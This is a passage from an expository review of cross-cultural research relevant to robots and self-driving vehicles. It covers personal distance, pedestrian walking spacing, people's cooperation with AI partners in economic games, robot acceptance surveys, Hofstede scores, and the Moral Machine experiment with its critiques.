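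The results do not fit Hall's grouping well. Lifehacker's summary lists Romania, Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda among the countries where people most value their space. Saudi Arabia would be a contact culture in Hall's grouping, and it is hot, so it also goes against the temperature trend. Romania's place on the list is based on 56 people, the smallest sample in the study.

The paper gives worldwide average distances of 135 cm for strangers, 92 cm for acquaintances and 32 cm for close friends or partners. These figures are not safe to use as averages, or as a machine's default distances, because the same three numbers appear as intercepts in the paper's statistical models. The intercepts seem to be predictions for a person aged zero in a country with an average temperature of 0 °C.

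Marking a line on paper is also different from standing next to somebody. The drawing did not show the other person's sex. *Perceived Interpersonal Distances* (Chen, Lee and Rahman, 2023) found that this affected how much distance young Taiwanese and Southeast Asian people wanted, as did whether the other person wore a mask. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (2024) compared surveys from before the pandemic and from mid-2021, with nearly 14,000 responses in all. Preferred distances had grown by 54%, with increases in every country. Yet people reported touching each other more than before, so their stated preferences were a poor guide to their reported behaviour. After an increase that large, any table of national distances could be out of date within a few years.

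### Walking in single file

People in crowds cannot always keep the distance they want. *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures* (Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty, 2009) examined how much space they actually leave. People in India and Germany walked round the same 17.3-metre loop, which was too narrow for overtaking. The researchers varied the number of walkers from 1 to 34 and timed each person over a two-metre stretch.

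Alone in the loop, Indians walked at 1.27 m/s and Germans at 1.24 m/s, which is no real difference. As the loop filled up, everyone slowed down, but the Germans slowed down more. In both countries, a straight line described the relation between speed and spacing well:

*h* = *a* + *bv*

Here *h* is the distance in metres from one person to the next, measured from body to body rather than across the gap between them, and *v* is their speed in m/s. The number *a* is the spacing at which people stop, and *b* is the extra spacing they want for each additional metre per second. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) later added French data. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

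| | *a* (m) | *b* (s) | Spacing at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.67 m |
| Germany | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.88 m |
| France | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.83 m |

With one metre per person, the formula gives a speed of 0.88 m/s for the Indian line and 0.62 m/s for the German one, so about 40% more people would pass a given point each minute in India. If a robot kept a German distance in an Indian queue, people would think they could step into the gap.

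The French figures make it harder to rank countries by how much room people need. The French stopped further apart than the Germans, but at 0.5 m/s they walked closer together. The French study even suggests that pedestrian behaviour may be broadly universal. The groups were also not well matched, since all the Indian walkers were men while the German group was mixed. Each group came mostly from one institution and its surroundings. *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences* (Bilintoh and Zhang, 2022) also reports a difference between countries on similar loops, with somewhat faster walking in China than in Ghana at the same density.

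### Differences between countries and within them

Knowing which country it is in helps a machine predict some behaviours more than others. The observations in Strasbourg and Nagoya allow a rough comparison, because they cover both crossing decisions and walking speed at the same seven sites. If the two cities are weighted equally, the city accounts for about half of the variation in whether people who arrived on red went on to cross, but less than 2% of the variation in how fast they walked. The first figure would probably be lower if the study covered forty cities instead of two that differ so sharply. For comparison, only about 13% of the variation in the tightness survey lay between nations.

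Personal distance varies widely within a country. Among 614 Croatians who did the drawing task before the pandemic, the average distance from a stranger was 109 cm, with a standard deviation of 29 cm, according to figures in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System*. If the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of Croatians wanted either less than 80 cm or more than 138 cm. Two countries would have to differ in temperature by 35 °C for their average distances to differ by one standard deviation, or 29 cm.

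In the dashcam data, country averages for the time to start crossing had a standard deviation of 0.87 seconds. The difference between day and night within a single country could be larger. People waited 2.53 seconds longer by day than by night in Japan, and 1.22 seconds longer in India. These figures may be as unstable as the Brazilian one, but the evidence for age differences is stronger. Alam and colleagues cite a study of 1,911 older people in São Paulo, aged 70 on average, who walked at 0.75 m/s, slower than the average for any country in the final dashcam ranking.

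Places can differ in how much people vary, not only in their averages. With 15 people in the loop, walking speeds ranged from 0.63 to 1.11 m/s in India but only from 0.81 to 0.96 m/s in Germany. A robot tuned to the German group would misjudge speeds more often in the Indian group, even if the averages were identical. A later section covers how well prediction models trained in one country work in another.

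A self-driving vehicle can measure a particular pedestrian's speed within a second or two, so it hardly needs a national average. It cannot tell in advance whether someone standing at a red light will step out, so local knowledge is more useful there. But Nagoya's 5.7% comes from four crossings in one city, and Pelé and colleagues want to repeat the study elsewhere in both countries. Until someone does, a few hours of video from a crossing would be a better guide to how people behave there than knowing which country it is in.

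## Do people in different countries treat machines differently?

The pedestrians in Strasbourg and Nagoya were dealing with human drivers. People may not feel they owe a machine the same consideration, and how much they feel they owe it could also vary between countries.

Two cars approach each other on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they can squeeze past each other. If only one slows down, the other can drive through at full speed. If neither does, both have to brake and stop, which takes longer than slowing down would have. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) use this example to illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both end up worse off if both are selfish. They tested whether people are more willing to take advantage of the other player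 when it is an AI.

### Playing for money against an AI

Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan through an online job site and compared them with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study of theirs. Each person played one game once, for real money, against either another participant or an AI. The researchers use "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives.

About two thirds of the participants played the Trust game. The first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player, who then knows that the first has cooperated, chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. In Japan, the selfish choice earned the second player an extra ¥60, roughly half a US dollar.

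The other participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Cooperating is riskier in this game because a player who cooperates with a selfish partner earns nothing, while one who is also selfish earns 30 points.

The instructions described the AI as developed to care about outcomes much as people do. It actually cooperated at random, at the same rate as human players had in the same role, so if people treated it differently from a person, they were reacting to the label rather than its behaviour.

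| Share who cooperated | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

First players in both countries trusted the AI at least as readily as they trusted a person. The countries differed in how second players repaid that trust. American second players were less than half as likely to share with an AI as with a human. The researchers call this algorithm exploitation, a greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human. Distrust cannot explain it, because these players already knew that the AI had cooperated.

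Afterwards, participants rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, average guilt was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the US. Americans who had exploited a human felt guiltier, at 1.5, while people in Japan felt about equally guilty whichever partner they had exploited. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI still rated their happiness at 5.1.

These ratings come only from people who exploited their partner, so they leave out anyone who cooperated because they expected to feel terrible otherwise. The ratings therefore don't establish that guilt stops people in Japan from exploiting their partners. Karpus and colleagues accept that they have shown only a correlation.

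### How strong is the evidence from Japan?

The experiment found no statistically significant difference in how people in Japan treated an AI and a human, but this does not show that they treat the two equally. For their main test, the researchers combined second players in the Trust game with Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected their partner to cooperate. In Japan, 61% of this group cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. If people in this group were equally likely to cooperate with either, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 11% of the time (p = 0.111).

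The study was also too small to be conclusive. If the true gap were as large as the observed one, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. If the 69% is taken as exact, the confidence interval for the cooperation rate towards AI runs from about 48% to 73%, and a rate at the lower end would mean considerable exploitation.

There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the US. It comes from comparing the odds of cooperation, meaning the number of people who cooperate for each one who doesn't. Among American second players in the Trust game, the odds were about 3 with a human partner and 0.5 with an AI, so the odds with an AI were 17% of those with a human. In Japan they were 65%. The Japanese figure is nearly four times the American one, and chance would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equivalent ratio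 among players who expected cooperation was only 1.8, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Most of the evidence for a difference between the countries therefore comes from the Trust game.

The Americans also played earlier than the Japanese participants, who played between June and August 2021. Both groups played before ChatGPT was released, so people who are now used to talking to AI systems might behave differently.

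Nobody benefited from the points the AI earned, but a delivery robot has an owner and a customer waiting for a parcel. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew another person would receive its winnings. Americans might therefore treat a delivery robot better than they treated the AI in the game, particularly if they thought about the customer. Japanese participants may already have been imagining a person behind the AI or worrying about their own reputation, but the experiment did not test either possibility.

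Karpus and colleagues suggest that if people behave on the road as they do in these games, self-driving taxis should catch on in Tokyo before New York. But regulators and taxi companies also influence which city adopts them first, so the order would be weak evidence about exploitation. A later section covers how exploitation affects self-driving vehicles that drive cautiously.

### Stepping out in front of a self-driving vehicle

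For *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) tested 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney, Australia, in the same virtual street. Each participant wore a headset and motion sensors and stood at a crossing with a group of virtual pedestrians while a self-driving vehicle approached.

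The vehicle braked gently from 18 km/h, hard from 30 km/h, or gently from 30 km/h. It needed about 7 metres to stop in the first two cases and about 19 metres in the third, which took it past the crossing. The virtual pedestrians waited for the vehicle to stop, stepped out towards the end of its braking, or set off before it began to brake. Each participant experienced all nine combinations.

The researchers measured how far away the vehicle was when the participant stepped into its lane. In six of the nine combinations, the Spanish participants stepped out when it was significantly further away than the Australians did. Martín Serrano and colleagues consider this more daring, because the vehicle had shown less sign of stopping. When the virtual pedestrians set off early, the Spanish participants tended to go earlier too, even if the vehicle was not going to yield. The Australians did so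 only when it braked gently from the lower speed. Yet in most situations the Australians reported being more influenced by the people around them, so participants' reports were a poor guide to how they acted.

The researchers counted a difference as significant at the 90% level, which is lenient for nine comparisons. The comparisons are also not independent, because a few unusually bold people in Alcalá would have affected all nine. The two sites used different headsets. Sixty percent of the Sydney group were of Asian origin, and the researchers took their results as support for the idea that pedestrians of Asian origin are more cautious than those of European origin. But comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of ancestry from that of other differences between Alcalá and Sydney.

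The experiment also had no human-driven car for comparison, and the Spanish participants may just be bolder around all traffic. To find out whether they treat machines differently, the researchers would have to repeat the approaches with a visible driver, much as Karpus and colleagues compared an AI with a human partner.

### Accepting a robot and treating it well

Attitude surveys measure whether people want the machine there at all. In the survey of existence acceptance mentioned in the first section, Zeng and colleagues showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and a metre high. They asked participants whether they would accept such robots in their city, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan.

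Both averages are high, and the gap between them is small. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen German participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese one about 56% of the time. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and it was one of 21 the researchers tested. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about one result this strong on average.

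The differences in fear are better supported. Japanese participants gave higher ratings for fear (2.77 against 2.21) and for feeling physically threatened (3.27 against 2.52), though both are still low on a seven-point scale. Some of the difference could come from a greater reluctance in Japan to give extreme answers, since the Japanese averages for acceptance, trust, fear and threat are all nearer the middle of the scale. Gelfand's team corrected for such habits in its tightness survey, but these averages are uncorrected. Such a reluctance would not explain why Japanese participants expected to enjoy the robot more (5.07 against 4.81). Karpus and colleagues checked for a similar problem and found that their Japanese participants were willing to report strong feelings when both players had cooperated.

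Zeng and colleagues also looked for what predicts acceptance in each country. The numbers show how strongly acceptance changed with each factor.

| Predictor of acceptance | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms in favour of such robots | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Usefulness | 0.25 | – |
| Interest | 0.25 | – |
| Anger | −0.18 | – |
| Trust | – | 0.31 |
| Surprise | – | 0.16 |
| Fear | – | −0.25 |

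It would be premature for a city council to conclude from this that it should stress usefulness to Germans and reassurance to people in Japan. The researchers used an algorithm that infers cause and effect from patterns in the answers, with acceptance fixed in advance as the last step. They ran it on 5,000 resampled versions of the data and kept a link if it appeared in more than half of them. A link that appeared in 55% of the German runs and 45% of the Japanese ones would therefore look like a national difference. The dashes also refer only to direct links. Trust had one of the largest overall effects on acceptance in both countries, though in Germany it worked through other factors.

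People in Japan were less keen on a robot in the survey but kinder to an AI in the games. These results are compatible, because someone may not want a robot on their street and still feel bad about cheating it. If people believe that a machine has feelings, they could find it both more unsettling and more deserving of fair treatment. The studies also compared Japan with different countries, and an AI in an online game has little in common with a floor cleaner. To see how acceptance and fair treatment are related, researchers would need to ask the same people the acceptance question and have them play the Trust game.

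Attitudes also depend on the machine. *Understanding acceptance of autonomous vehicles in Japan, UK, and Germany* (2022) reports surveys of 3,000 people about self-driving vehicles. Opinion was broadly positive in Japan, neutral in the UK and negative in Germany. Japan and Germany were in the opposite order for cleaning robots. But the surveys took place at different times: January 2017 in Japan, March 2018 in the UK and the end of 2018 in Germany. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona on 18 March 2018, during the British survey. Some of the apparent difference between countries may be a change in opinion after the crash.

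### How close should a robot come?

In *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*, Michiel Joosse and colleagues studied how a robot should approach a small group of people. They showed a virtual robot to 86 people in the US, 66 in Argentina and 29 in China, and asked whether its position was appropriate. The Chinese participants preferred the robot to be closer to the group than the Americans and Argentinians did. Edward Hall's division of cultures into contact and noncontact would have predicted that the Argentinians would want it closest. But the Chinese sample was small, and its average age was 30, compared with 43 for the Americans, so age could explain part of the difference.

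Another study only partly fit Hall's division. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies, describes how 12 German and 12 Arab participants placed robots at what seemed a good distance for conversation. The Arab participants placed them closer to each other and to themselves. But when the researchers had robots talk to people at both the "German" and the "Arab" distance, they found no strong evidence that either group preferred its own. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a 2026 review, still cites the initial difference as a reason to doubt that one distance will suit everyone.

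Even reliable figures for how close people stand to each other would not be enough to work out how close a robot should come. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues do not expect human customs for approaching someone to carry over directly to robots, because robots differ from people in too many ways. For example, a metre-long floor cleaner has no face to show where its attention is, so people might want more room around it than around a stranger.

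### Why might Japan be different?

Many writers attribute Japanese attitudes to animism, the belief that objects can have souls, which they trace to Shinto and Buddhism. Consistent with this, Karpus and colleagues cite a finding that more people in Japan than in the US believe robots can feel emotions such as fear, pleasure and pain. Someone who believes this has a reason to feel guilty about exploiting a robot.

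Other evidence fits the animism explanation less well. If animism made people in Japan fond of robots in general, they should score highly in attitude surveys, but Lim and colleagues conclude that the country's supposed "robot mania" is far from established. In one comparison of seven countries, Americans had the most positive attitudes. German and Japanese participants found the cleaning robot about equally warm. In the games, people's religiosity made no systematic difference to whether they cooperated, although religiosity is a crude measure of animism.

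People may also report the attitude they think is expected of them. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study that tried to avoid this by timing how quickly people paired pictures of humans and robots with good and bad words. Japanese participants reported warmer feelings towards robots than American participants did, but the timings showed a similar preference for humans in both countries.

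None of these studies measured animistic belief and treatment of machines in the same people. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking players in both countries whether they think objects can have souls. If animism explains the difference, players who believe this should exploit the AI less than nonbelievers in the same country.

Exposure to robots is the other popular explanation, but it doesn't predict much because it can explain positive and negative attitudes equally well. Japan makes and uses a lot of robots, and its comics are full of friendly ones. Some researchers argue that familiarity makes people comfortable with robots. Others use it to explain negative attitudes, because people who know robots well also know their limitations.

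It is also unclear whether ordinary people in Japan have had more contact with robots. In the cleaning robot survey, Germans reported slightly more experience using them than Japanese participants did. Personal experience does seem to matter within countries. Lim and colleagues describe a study in which owners of Aibo, a robot dog, had more positive attitudes than non-owners, whatever their nationality. But those attitudes may be why they bought the robot, since people who dislike robots rarely buy one.

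The evidence does not clearly support a third explanation, that people in collectivist societies, who define themselves more by their relationships, cooperate more. The Japanese players cooperated with humans slightly less than the Americans did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues also mention research in China, usually considered more collectivist than Japan, where people thought it more acceptable to mistreat a self-driving vehicle than one with a human driver.

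### What is wrong with country averages?

Researchers often measure individualism with national scores developed by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each country receives a score from 0 to 100 on each of six dimensions, including individualism and "power distance", the extent to which people accept that power is unequally distributed. In *Cultural influence on autonomous vehicles acceptance*, Muzammel, Spichkova and Harland (2024) compare these scores with acceptance rates for self-driving vehicles from 12 studies covering 14 countries. They suggest that individualism might reduce acceptance. One of the surveys they use asked the same questions in six countries, so its answers can be compared between countries.

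| Country | Individualism score | Acceptance of fully self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 44% |
| Australia | 90 | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 40% |
| India | 48 | 80% |
| Japan | 46 | 41% |
| China | 20 | 76% |

Acceptance tracks national income more closely than individualism in these six countries. It is between 40% and 44% in the four richest and above 75% in the other two. Japan and India have almost the same individualism score, but acceptance is twice as high in India. Australia's individualism score is nearly double Japan's, yet the two countries have the same acceptance rate.

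Muzammel and colleagues also compare two earlier attempts to link Hofstede's dimensions to acceptance. In both, acceptance was higher where power distance was higher, but the results for the other five dimensions differed. One, the survey of Japan, the UK and Germany, linked acceptance to power distance and to "masculinity", Hofstede's term for an emphasis on achievement. The UK and Germany have identical scores on both dimensions, so neither dimension can explain why the British were more accepting than the Germans.

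Acceptance rates from different surveys are hard to compare because they depend on what people are asked. In one study in Pakistan, 64% of participants accepted partly automated vehicles but only about 26% accepted fully automated ones. That gap is as large as many of the gaps between countries.

Even a perfect correlation between countries might not hold among the people in them. Suppose country A is mostly collectivist and country B mostly individualist, and people accept robots at the following rates.

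| | Share who are collectivist | Collectivists who accept robots | Individualists who accept robots | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| Country B | 30% | 20% | 30% | 27% |

Country A is more collectivist and twice as accepting of robots, yet within each country individualists accept robots more readily than collectivists do. A designer who saw only the national averages would expect the opposite. Something else about country A, such as better robots, must account for its higher acceptance. The survey of Japan, the UK and Germany cites a warning against applying Hofstede's scores to individuals, but notes that researchers still use the scores widely.

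The problem is worse when a study compares only two countries. Japan and the US differ in religion, language, city layout and many other ways. Any of these could explain a difference in behaviour, and the comparison can't show which one does. Dividing the world into East and West also hides differences within each. According to Lim and colleagues, British psychology students trusted a robot more than Italian students did, but were less willing to use one in their future work. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes similar contrasts within Korea. Korean parents were less resistant to robot tutors than parents in Japan or Spain, while Korean students had more negative views of robots' influence on society than students in Japan or the US.

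Small samples make it even harder to tell national differences from personal ones. One brain activity study that Lim and colleagues reviewed compared a single Japanese person with a single Chinese person.

A country average can still be a reasonable first guess, as long as the machine can abandon it. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, older people in care homes spent two weeks with a robot that began with an English, Indian or Japanese cultural profile. In the second half of the test, the robot moved away from that profile as it learned what each person preferred. A cleaning robot in a station has only a few seconds with each passer-by, so it would have to learn from how people in that station usually react.

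## Do moral judgements about self-driving vehicles differ between cultures?

People in different countries may disagree about how close a robot should come and still agree about whom a machine should protect in an emergency. The largest attempt to test this is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving vehicle that was about to crash and chose who should die. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made in 233 countries and territories. They identified each visitor's country from the location of their device, so "culture" again means little more than where someone lives.

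### The crash scenarios

In every scenario the vehicle's brakes have failed, and it can only stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the vehicle. The visitor looks at pictures of both outcomes and clicks on the one they prefer.

The scenarios test nine factors. Six concern who is in the two groups: humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, and people of high or low social status (executives or homeless people). The other three are whether the vehicle has to swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

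Visitors judged 13 scenarios per session. Two scenarios focused on each of the six group factors, and one was completely random. Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters. There were about 26 million possible scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. Because a computer combined the factors at random, the researchers could separate the influence of age, for example, from that of legality, even though visitors saw both at once.

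### How to calculate a preference

The researchers measured each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one attribute changes the chance that people spare a group, averaged over all the other attributes. The 400 answers below are invented, and in each one the visitor had to choose between a young group and an old one.

| | Chose to spare the young | Chose to spare the old |
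|---|---|---|
| Vehicle must stay on course to spare the young | 155 | 45 |
| Vehicle must swerve to spare the young | 143 | 57 |

Visitors spared the young in 298 of 400 cases (74.5%) and the old in 102 (25.5%). The AMCE of being young is the difference, 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. In the same table, visitors chose to stay on course in 155 + 57 = 212 cases (53%) and to swerve in 47%, so the AMCE of staying on course is 0.06. Both values match the real worldwide results.

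An AMCE of 0.49 does not measure how many people want age to count. The result would be the same if 49% of visitors always saved the young and the other 51% ignored age, or if all visitors favoured the young but saved the old in about a quarter of cases because of some other factor. A government would want to know which is true, because in the first case most people think age should make no difference.

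The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the website pairs. The main results come from scenarios that always set young against old. If both groups had been the same age in half the scenarios, visitors would have spared any given group 50% of the time in those. The overall figure would then fall to about 62% for the young and rise to about 38% for the old, halving the AMCE without any change in visitors' preferences.

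Awad and colleagues expect that adding such scenarios would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, but not the effect of the number of lives. It is therefore risky to infer from a factor's larger AMCE that people care more about it. Comparisons between countries are safer, since visitors everywhere faced the same kinds of pairs.

### Same direction, different strength

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next table shows how far each of the nine preferences varied among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The ranges are approximate because they were read from plots. The last column converts each AMCE into the share of cases in which people spared the favoured group, or in which they chose to stay on course.

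| Preference | AMCE in different countries | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| High over low status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Fit over large people | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
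| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

Countries differed mostly in how strong a preference was, and seldom in its direction. Even where the preference for the young was weakest, people spared the young group about 70% of the time. People favoured women in nearly all countries, though the preference disappeared in a few places. In MIT News' *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, Awad describes the main preferences as shared to some degree everywhere, though their strength varies.

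The researchers gave each country a profile of nine AMCEs. A program started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. Near the end, three large groups remained.

| Group | Members include | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
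| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

All three groups favoured people crossing legally to about the same extent, and all three slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

The labels make the groups sound more distinct than they are. Before comparing countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the nine preferences to count equally, which gave tiny differences in willingness to swerve the same weight as much larger differences about pets. The number of groups also depends on where one stops merging them. When they stopped at nine, Vietnam and Tunisia were in the same group as Britain and the United States, while Brazil was with Poland and Russia. They compared these nine groups with a well-known map of the world's cultural regions. The match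 was far better than random grouping would produce, but about 41% of countries did not come from the region most common in their group.

### What goes with the differences?

Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences with other facts about each country. They used Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

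| Countries with… | …also have | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| More individualism | A stronger preference for saving more lives | 0.50 |
| More individualism | A stronger preference for the young | 0.43 |
| Stronger rule of law | A stronger preference for legal crossers | 0.30 |
| More income inequality | A stronger preference for high status | 0.41 |
| Better survival prospects for women | A stronger preference for women | 0.29 |
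| More cultural distance from the US | Preferences less like those in the US | 0.49 |

A country's rank for cultural distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in its rank for moral distance (ρ = 0.49). The researchers measured cultural distance with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, so the correlation is some evidence that people using the website weren't just clicking at random.

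As with the diplomats' parking, experience of weak enforcement may explain the link with the rule of law. People who are used to it may blame a pedestrian less for crossing on red. But the effect is small. The gap between sparing legal and illegal crossers was 3.4 percentage points wider where the rule of law was one standard deviation stronger. The law may also influence moral judgement directly. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), Huang cites his earlier experiment about a runaway train, in which telling people what the law said could change what they thought was right.

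The correlation with inequality has at least two possible explanations. People who see rich and poor treated differently every day may come to accept it. Or the people in very unequal countries who found the website may have been unusually well off and favoured people like themselves. Awad and colleagues raise this second possibility. If it is right, the correlation reflects who answered rather than what the country as a whole believes.

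Countries with a common history also resemble each other in many ways. Moral distance from the US correlated even more strongly, at 0.58, with genetic distance, which the researchers used as a measure of how long ago populations separated. The genes in question don't affect behaviour, so the correlation shows how easily anything that follows migration and settlement can appear to predict moral preferences. Common history also means that Argentina and Uruguay, for example, are hardly two independent pieces of evidence about individualism.

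### Three older dilemmas in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people answered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that philosophers use to test when it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. They answered on a part of the same website that did not involve self-driving vehicles.

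In all three scenarios, a runaway railway vehicle will kill five workers unless someone acts. In Switch, a man can divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert it towards one worker, but the other track leads back to the five, and they survive only because that worker's body stops the vehicle. In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of it. The one death is a side effect in Switch but the means of saving the five in Footbridge, which also requires physical force.

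On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers conclude that it probably comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local custom. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, especially in Footbridge.

Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan were. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Comparing only the US and Japan would therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West.

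Acceptance of these sacrifices was higher in countries with more relational mobility, where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67 across the 23 countries with data. Other research has found that people trust someone less if they endorse such sacrifices. Seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace, which could discourage people from endorsing a sacrifice, or even from considering it. But the trend came mostly from a handful of Asian countries, and Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a Max Planck Institute for Human Development announcement that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

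### Who answered?

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. About 70% of those who gave details about themselves were men, and most respondents were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

Awad and colleagues reply that these are the people most likely to be interested in self-driving vehicles and to use them first. They also reweighted the American answers to match the US population in age, sex, income and education. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much, and the strongest preferences kept their order.

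Reweighting helps, but it assumes that a 70-year-old woman who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like other women of her age, income and education. The researchers reweighted the data for only one of the 130 countries. Early users of self-driving vehicles are also the wrong group to ask about harm to bystanders. An older person who never intends to ride in a self-driving vehicle still has to cross the road in front of one, and would be at greater risk under a rule that favoured the young.

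Better evidence comes from a smaller survey by two critics, Bigman and Gray (2020). In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they questioned 2,352 people in the US and Britain, recruited to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity. When participants had to choose between two groups, the results closely matched the worldwide ones, so self-selection doesn't seem to explain the main preferences in those two countries. The survey doesn't show whether the same is true in the Eastern and Southern groups, where internet users may differ more from everyone else.

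### What if people want equal treatment?

Bigman and Gray objected mainly to the forced choice. A visitor who thinks that a vehicle should ignore sex still has to choose whether it kills the men or the women. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) points out that forcing a choice produces results that appear to support sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless.

Bigman and Gray gave half of their participants a third option, to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of people saved the women. With the third option available, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Most people also chose equal treatment when the groups differed in age, status or fitness. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the website had made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that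 the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

In their published reply, Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggest that fewer people would choose the third option if it said the vehicle "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second survey, in which the third option was for the vehicle to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though a different sample may explain some of the fall. Even so, 92.6% still wanted the vehicle to ignore sex, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The exception was legality, where 53.1% wanted to spare people who obeyed the law.

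The reply also contains new data from the website. After their 13 decisions, visitors could move a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. The 585,531 people who answered still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, the most common answer was the midpoint. The one clear contradiction was over status, where visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the scenarios but wanted equal treatment on the slider.

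However, the sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preferences, not at the midpoint. The estimate was based on the choices the visitor had just made, so for someone who had mostly saved children, the age slider started on the side of the young. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but people often adjust too little from a starting point, so the method probably understates support for equality.

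Both sides' evidence suggests that most people don't want vehicles to discriminate by sex, fitness or status. The results for age depend on the method. About 80% of people chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first survey, but visitors who used the sliders favoured the young. Both sides found a preference for saving more lives, and the number of lives was the only factor in the first survey for which equal treatment was not the most popular answer.

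This also changes how to interpret the country groups. The Southern group differs from the others largely in its stronger preferences for women, fit people and people of high status, which people tend to disown when given the chance. The reply combines the slider responses from all countries, and Bigman and Gray surveyed only two, so it is not known whether people in Mexico or Japan would disown these preferences too. If they did, much of the apparent moral difference between the groups would be a difference in bias rather than in what people want from a vehicle.

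### Crash rules and public opinion

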